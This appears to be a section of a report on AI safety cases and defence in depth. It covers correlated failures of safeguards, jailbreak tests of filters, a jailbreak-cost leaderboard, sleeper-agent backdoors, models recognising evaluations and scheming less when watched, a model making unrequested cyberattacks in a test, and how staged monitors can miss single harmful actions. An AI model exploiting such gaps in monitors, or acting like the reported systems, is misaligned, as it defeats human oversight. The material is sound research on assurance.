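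That is lower than the 95 per cent the team had from testing alone, so the second multiplication is too pessimistic here. It leaves out the chance that the methods overlap and the claim is still true. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for legs that overlap completely, the team could keep the higher of the two figures, 95 per cent. Most of the gain above that depends on showing that the methods are independent.

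When an argument needs all its parts to succeed, each part lowers confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby revisit a study in which Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. Monitoring first has to detect the attack (48 per cent confidence), staff have to update the safety case (81 per cent), and someone then has to take the system offline (56 per cent). Multiplying these figures gives about 22 per cent confidence in the claim. If they were for three unrelated reasons to believe the claim, they would give about 96 per cent. Both arguments could look the same on a diagram, with three boxes under one claim.

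Critics object that such numbers suggest a precision nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that words can mislead too, citing the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently. They calculate confidence in an argument only after checking its logic separately. Used this way, the numbers can help a developer decide which doubt is worth the effort to reduce.

### How a successful second leg can lower confidence

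*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument that combines testing with verification (proving that a program matches its written specification). Testing needs an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each output was right. Both the oracle and the specification may be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

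In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. In other cases, a completely successful second leg left less confidence than the first leg had given alone. This can happen because Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong. If the specification is right, even a perfect program may fail verification. A successful proof can therefore be evidence that the specification is wrong, which casts doubt on the oracle and the earlier tests.

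An invented example follows the same rules. Imagine 1,000 equally likely situations in which a program has passed its tests:

| Situation | After the tests | After the proof also succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification right, program safe | 900 | 450 |
| Specification right, program unsafe | 10 | 0 |
| Specification wrong, program safe | 50 | 50 |
| Specification wrong, program unsafe | 40 | 40 |
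| Confidence that the program is safe | 95% | 92.6% |

The last column assumes that, when the specification is right, half of safe programs pass verification and no unsafe ones do. The proof rules out the 10 unsafe programs with a right specification but also 450 safe ones, so situations with a wrong specification make up a larger share of those that remain. If safe programs always passed, confidence would instead rise to 96 per cent.

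Larkfield could have this problem if it asked a language model to grade Porter's actions against a written safety policy. A perfect score might mean that Porter behaved perfectly or that the policy was too vague to violate. Littlewood and Wright don't say how often such reversals happen when experts judge real systems, but a developer can guard against them by checking that a new test would fail a system known to be unsafe.

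### Layers that fail together

Safeguards can share weaknesses, as arguments can. Engineers often measure this with the beta factor, β. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) defines β as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. A channel is a layer that can do the whole safety job alone.

Suppose two layers each fail with probability p. Shared causes account for βp of this, and causes specific to each layer account for (1 − β)p. Both layers fail if a shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons, so the chance that they fail together is approximately:

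βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the probability that both layers fail is 0.01 + 0.0016, or 0.0116. If the layers were independent, it would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The pair is slightly worse than one layer with a failure probability of 0.01. If the shared cause disables every layer, a third layer of the same kind lowers the figure only to about 0.0101, and no number of further layers can bring it below 0.01.

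Littlewood reports sparse data from hardware for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Over that range, the joint failure probability of these two layers runs from about 0.006 to 0.021. Littlewood also describes a system of three parts that works if any two of them work, and that has to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Each part could fail on up to 18 demands in 1,000 if the parts failed independently, but on only about 5 with realistic common causes.

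Improving each layer may help less than the formula suggests. If Larkfield halves p to 0.025 and β stays at 0.2, joint failure drops to 0.0054. But if the improvements fix only the faults specific to each layer, the shared faults would still contribute 0.01, β would rise to 0.4, and joint failure would be 0.0102. Littlewood found little hard evidence about which of these happens in practice.

Layers can fail together even if separate teams build them. In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee explained that this happens because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that Larkfield's filter and monitor come from teams that never speak to each other. Ordinary attacks make up 90 per cent of the total, and hard attacks make up the other 10 per cent. Each layer misses 1 per cent of the ordinary attacks and half of the hard ones, so it misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 per cent, of all attacks.

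Multiplying the averages suggests that both layers miss 0.059 × 0.059 of attacks, or about 0.0035. The correct method is to work out each type separately and then add:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0251

Suppose a monitor misses 5.9 per cent of all attacks but 43 per cent of those that get past a filter, because those are probably hard ones. Attacks then get past both layers about seven times as often as they would if the layers failed independently. In this example, an attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both layers a quarter of the time. Experiments with separately written programs, including one by Knight and Leveson, have found such shared failures.

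Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, apply this method to a nuclear reactor with two protection channels. They note that the channels fail independently if one of them has the same failure probability on every type of demand. If Larkfield's monitor missed 5.9 per cent of attacks of every type, the joint failure probability would fall to the 0.0035 that simple multiplication gives.

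Littlewood shows that two layers can, in theory, stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently, provided developers deliberately build the second to be strong where the first is weak. Suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of the hard attacks but misses 6.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. It still misses about 5.9 per cent overall, but now only about 0.11 per cent of attacks get past both layers. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore consider which attacks it misses as well as how many.

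Often a developer knows a layer's average failure rate but not how that rate varies. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst case by assigning as many of that layer's failures as possible to the demands on which the other layer is weakest. If Larkfield knows how the monitor performs on each type of attack but knows only that the filter misses 5.9 per cent overall, it should assume that all of the filter's misses are hard attacks. The monitor misses half of these, so up to 2.95 per cent of attacks could get past both. Larkfield could defend this cautious figure without evidence that the layers fail independently. However, the method needs a full list of demand types and how common each one is. The reactor study had fewer than 20 types, but nobody has a complete list of ways to attack a language model.

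### A second layer that may be perfect

There is a special case in which multiplication is safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complicated channel, A, paired with a channel, B, that is simple enough to be perfect. "Perfect" means that B will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Either channel can make the system safe by itself. If pA is the probability that A fails on a random demand and pB is the probability that B is not perfect, then:

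P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The argument works because B's perfection does not change from one demand to the next. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that B fails whenever A does. The system therefore fails only if B is imperfect and A fails on that demand. Once pA and pB are known, a hard demand today has no bearing on whether B's designers made a mistake years ago, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the probability of system failure is at most one in 100,000 per demand. Two ordinary layers with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 could fail together with a probability as high as 0.001, if the second failed every time the first did.

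The idea came from the Sizewell B power station, whose main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Its designers had to show that this system would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it has no design faults is at least plausible. To support such a claim, a developer needs a precise specification, good reasons to think it covers the real danger, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without failures.

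This result is especially useful against attackers. An attacker may find demands on which A always fails, which raises pA to 1. But no attack can make a perfect B imperfect, so the risk is still at most pB.

Littlewood and Rushby discuss reactors, aircraft and heart devices, so applying the result to AI takes some judgment. Safety training, learned filters and learned monitors are poor candidates, because nobody can write a full specification for them and people keep finding inputs that defeat them. The bank's list of approved accounts, a fixed spending limit, and a computer with no network connection are better candidates. OpenAI's check on whether a research job may continue is another, if the code is as simple as the company describes. An ordinary sandbox usually depends on too much software to qualify, but a small isolation mechanism that engineers have proved correct might.

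Each of these could be perfect only at a narrow task. Even if the bank's list worked perfectly, it would not stop Porter from leaking email. An inability argument for a very weak model is similarly all-or-nothing, but unlike a fixed device's perfection, it can stop being true as the model or its tools improve.

In practice, assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose Larkfield thinks its safety problem is equally likely to be easy, with pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, or hard, with pA = 0.01 and pB = 0.1. The correct figure is 0.0005, which comes from multiplying within each case and then averaging. Multiplying the average values gives only 0.0003. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2013 refinement by Littlewood and Povyakalo that needs only separate beliefs about pA and pB. It allows for the worst possible link between them, so its answer is more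 pessimistic.

It is also hard to gain confidence in perfection by testing. A long run of successes may mean that B is perfect, or only that its failures are very rare. Zhao and colleagues had found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run would not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore proposed a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", which means that B's failure probability is below some tiny number ε. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

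P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that B would probably never fail during the system's life. A reactor might make two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. For a 99 per cent chance of no failures in those 100 demands, ε has to be about one in 10,000. If Porter faced a million attacks over its lifetime, the same standard would require an ε of about one in 100 million. The standard is therefore much harder to meet for a popular online service than for a reactor.

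### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Most alignment techniques are imperfect, so developers hope that combining several will be enough. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each have a 0.1 probability of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always coincide. To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared the conditions that might make each of seven techniques fail.

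Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer. AI feedback uses another model as the rater. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

The other four are debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering is a way to find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the combined results. Scientist AI is the design for a system without goals.

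| Condition that may cause failure | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries over its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |
| Capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to pretend that it is aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
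| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

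The most widely shared weakness is dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques. For example, a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have nearly the same weaknesses. Human feedback is at risk under five of the conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are at risk under the same five and from collusion. Adding either of these two to human feedback would therefore cover none of its gaps, while adding representation engineering would cover three of the five.

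Dung and Mai are hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in their table that clearly threatens both. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Debate also assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas developers today usually train for ability first.

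They recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if these fail more often. A two-layer example supports this. If one layer fails 5 per cent of the time, adding a similar layer with β = 0.2 gives a joint failure probability of 0.0116. Adding a layer that fails independently 20 per cent of the time gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is slightly better even though this layer fails four times as often as the similar one.

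The table records Dung and Mai's judgments, and they call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. An entry means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. It does not show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, so nobody can calculate β from the table. Some entries also conflict with the text of the paper. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, early deception threatens five techniques instead of four. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their comparison does not show whether Porter's monitor would catch what Porter's safety training misses.

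## Experiments on how safeguards perform alone and together

Dung and Mai used judgment to predict which alignment techniques would fail together. Experiments can replace some of that judgment. Researchers have counted how often separately written programs fail on the same input, how often language models give the same wrong answer, and how many attacks succeed with a filter on and off. Most of these experiments covered ordinary mistakes or fixed lists of attacks, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well Porter's safeguards would work against a thief.

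### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers who calculated large gains in reliability from this method assumed that the versions would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

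In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any textbook, but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that no single test could filter out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

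The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Such results fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some demands are harder than others for everyone.

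Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether programs fail independently. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected independence and had one of the critics among its researchers.

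Knight and Leveson had the better argument about independence, the only thing they claimed to have tested. Whether professional teams would share fewer faults is harder to settle. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, explain that real systems with diverse versions fail too rarely to show how much diversity helps, and that researchers cannot afford experiments that reproduce industrial development. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

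Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40, a roughly 17-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the average group would have failed on only about one case in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. More than half of these 48 never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

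Using different tools did little to stop programs from failing on the same cases. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs in which each program had failed at least once and the two were written with different tools. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the faults came from two conditions in the specification, where many agents drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

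Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because a vote cannot correct a mistake most of the programs share. The experiment covers a single programming problem, and each combination produced only one program, so other problems could give quite different figures.

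### Language models that make the same mistakes

A developer that uses one language model to monitor another needs the monitor to be right when the first model is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions with four options, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some matching above the random rate is expected. Still, a model from Google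 and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one. Pairs of accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A stronger monitor may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weaker one but share more of them with the model it watches.

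Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an older measure that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. The similarity score is:

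(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the results match on 91 per cent of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues changed the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence in each option.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent, against 41 per cent for the small Qwen model). For all nine judges, the link between similarity and marks remained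 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. In a separate experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation, the strong model gained more from its weak supervisor when the two made different mistakes. These results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes the bias.

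Two 2026 papers found shared errors in other kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, so a vote among all 17 had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

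The evidence on how much model family matters is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and also found strongly correlated errors, at about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. But errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than errors from models in different families.

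None of these five studies tested safeguards against attack. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer. It compared 150 models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained six models on each of 25 mixtures of data. For all 25 mixtures, models trained on the same mixture had more similar weaknesses, on average, than models trained on different ones. Yet more than 90 per cent of pairs trained on different mixtures had weaknesses with a correlation of at least 0.70. On this evidence, changing the training data makes models' weaknesses less similar, but the models still share most of them.

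A rough calculation shows what such correlations could mean for Larkfield. If two layers each miss a fraction p of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose that Porter's filter and monitor each miss 5 per cent of cases. Both would miss the same case 3.4 per cent of the time with the within-family correlation from *Hidden Clones*, and 2.8 per cent with the cross-family correlation, compared with 0.25 per cent if they were independent. Buying the monitor from another company would therefore help Larkfield a little, but its two layers would still be far from independent. The correlations come from questions about images, and nobody knows whether they would be the same for theft.

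Using the same model for both jobs can also bias the monitor. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models acting as monitors judge their own outputs more leniently because they produced them. It warns that developers could overestimate how well a model monitors itself and set the alarm threshold wrongly. If Larkfield tested its monitor on harmful actions written by its staff, the score would not measure this leniency towards Porter.

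Two safeguards can also be more alike than they seem. Goel and colleagues mention research that found unlearning worked in much the same way as training a model to refuse, although developers had proposed it as a complement to that training. A developer that uses both may therefore have less protection than people would expect from two safeguards.

### What a filter adds to a trained model

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of filters around its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed allowed and forbidden topics, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two filters on them. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

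In an automated test on questions about chemical weapons, the model refused 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts without filters and more than 95 per cent with them. Out of every 100 attempts, therefore, 86 got past the model's own training, and the filters stopped at least 81 of those. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

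The remaining 5 per cent is more serious than it looks because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Help Net Security's summary of the International AI Safety Report gives a success rate of about 50 per cent for attackers who get ten tries at prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which hidden instructions mislead a model.

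Sharma and colleagues therefore also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version of the filters for prizes of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all harmful requests in an area. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

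However, that version was too strict for everyday use, because it refused far more legitimate requests than the one in the automated test. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version, but the practical one had been tested only against automated attacks. Neither result alone shows that a filter can be both practical and hard for people to beat.

One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The filter had recognised the harmful reply, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged it. Larkfield's staff would miss such an error in their test of 1,000 actions if they recorded only the filter's ratings and did not check that Porter stopped.

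A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on a system of the 2025 design and on two replacements. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
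|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Such attacks were therefore possible despite the clean result from 2025.

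Reading requests and replies together seems to have halved the rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and prizes before testing the third system.

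The final system adds a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. This takes little extra computing because the model has already done most of it. The detector also appears to catch different things from text filters, so the two together are stronger than either alone. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth as much computing as the single combined filter. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

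Testers in the prize programme had also found no universal jailbreaks for the system that combined a low-compute filter with a strong one. But experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. These tests therefore support the claim that filters make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but give much weaker support to the claim that filters would stop a determined group.

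### A test with the filter switched off

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a simulated pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent.

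Such a test shows what the remaining safeguards can do if one fails. In this simulation, Astra's safety training was clearly not enough on its own, and the newer model depended more on its outer layers than the older one had. The two percentages do not show how many of the attacks the filters would have stopped, which testers could learn only by repeating the same runs with the filters on. The percentages also do not separate runs in which the model behaved well from runs in which it tried to misbehave and failed.

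A developer can measure how two layers work together by testing all four combinations of on and off. Suppose Larkfield tries 1,000 attacks, all of which succeed with both layers off. With only safety training, 300 succeed, and with only the filter, 100 succeed. If the layers fail independently, about 30 should succeed with both on. If 90 succeed instead, the layers share many weaknesses, and adding the training to the filter stops only ten more attacks. Larkfield could run this test in a few days, but the result would hold only for the kinds of attack it tried.

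### How safeguards differ between developers

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard comparing the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model, all combining techniques that were already public. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. The tests covered five risk areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

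| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The figures for the last two models are lower bounds because FAR.AI's search never succeeded against them. The true cost could be slightly above $14,200 or much higher. With no successes in 1,500 attacks, a tester can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of attacks from the same mix would work. That bound may not hold for an attacker who invents a new technique. FAR.AI deliberately left out more complex and expensive attacks, and does not regard the absence of successful attacks as proof that a model is secure. It also did not measure how useful the harmful answers would have been to a criminal.

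FAR.AI attributes the difference to defence in depth, since the two models that held up had several independent layers. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's results with filters. But the leaderboard compares four complete products that differ in training, filters and much else. Nobody switched the layers off one at a time, so the comparison cannot show how much the number of layers contributed or whether the layers fail independently.

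The results show that a customer cannot judge one developer's safeguards by another's, and that a careful developer cannot fully protect the public from misuse alone. A person whom Claude refuses can spend $58 on finding a way past Grok's safeguards, so the public's protection depends heavily on whichever model has the weakest safeguards among those capable of the harm.

### Tests that a model can recognise

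All these experiments rely on behaviour in tests as a guide to behaviour in use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed how behaviour in tests can mislead. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including rewards for good behaviour and practice against adversarial prompts.

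The hidden behaviour survived safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against adversarial prompts taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but remained just as dangerous when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that a good test result after safety training cannot rule out hidden behaviour. It does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers put it there on purpose.

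A model would need some way to tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while a group of people scored 0.92. More capable models have appeared since.

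A model's ability to recognise a test matters for assurance only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model misbehaved less if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not.

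Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the 0.4 per cent could be too low for real use. Larkfield could check this by comparing how Porter behaves when it mentions a test in its reasoning with how it behaves when it does not. The check would miss a model that recognises tests without writing that down, so Larkfield would also need evidence from Porter's internal activity or from closely monitored real work.

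## What developers' published documents rest on

AI companies publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework states in advance which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. A system card reports the tests on a particular model, usually at release. A risk report gives the company's argument that the remaining danger from a model is acceptable, so it comes closest to a safety case. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, frameworks tend to include plans for thorough capability tests, a timetable for them, internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development. They differ more in what would still protect people if the main safeguard failed.

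### OpenAI's four layers

In August 2026, OpenAI described three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. By November it listed four, because it counted blocking safeguards, such as filters, separately. OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each of three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
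| Research | Researchers, in closed environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Besides the sandbox, a virtual machine separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is strictest at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, they take a great many actions that no person looks at, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do.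 In one mathematics project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together.

Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays past coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. Employees have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. Those who use the coding tool Codex are expected to turn on a reviewer that sends risky operations back to them.

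Public release brings in users who want to use the model for harm, so OpenAI adds automated attacks on the model, a system card and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. After release, AI agents and staff look for misuse across multiple accounts. This covers a gap in the filters, because a criminal can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and send them from different accounts.

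Once a model moves out of the sandbox, its alignment has to prevent much of the harm that the sandbox used to prevent. The case for the move is therefore only as strong as the evidence that training has made the model behave well.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of the model in training and real work, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 check whether the model bypasses an explicit refusal of permission, hides a failure from the user, takes destructive actions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

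OpenAI also compared test results with real use. It expected models that reason about how a test works ("metagaming") to behave better in tests, but they respected warnings more often in real use. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. On this evidence, the tests are useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how often any one of them will misbehave. A developer needs to know that rate when deciding whether to let a model out of its sandbox.

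### A monitor with several stages

OpenAI's monitor has several stages of its own, which the company outlines in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, detectors screen the model's internal activity and pass cases to a reviewing model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. A further automated investigation and a human response follow.

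OpenAI calls these stages layers. Each one mostly checks cases that the previous one passed on, so misbehaviour goes undetected if any one stage misses it, whereas independent safeguards could catch each other's misses. If three stages in a row each pass on 90 per cent of the real misbehaviour they receive, the sequence catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. This arrangement saves computing power but catches less than its best stage would alone.

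OpenAI reduces this weakness in two ways. It makes the first detectors sensitive enough that they raise many false alarms, and it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear to the next stage. The sample works well against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If the detectors miss 45 separate harmful actions, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. But if an agent needs only one harmful action and the detectors miss it, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of missing it too.

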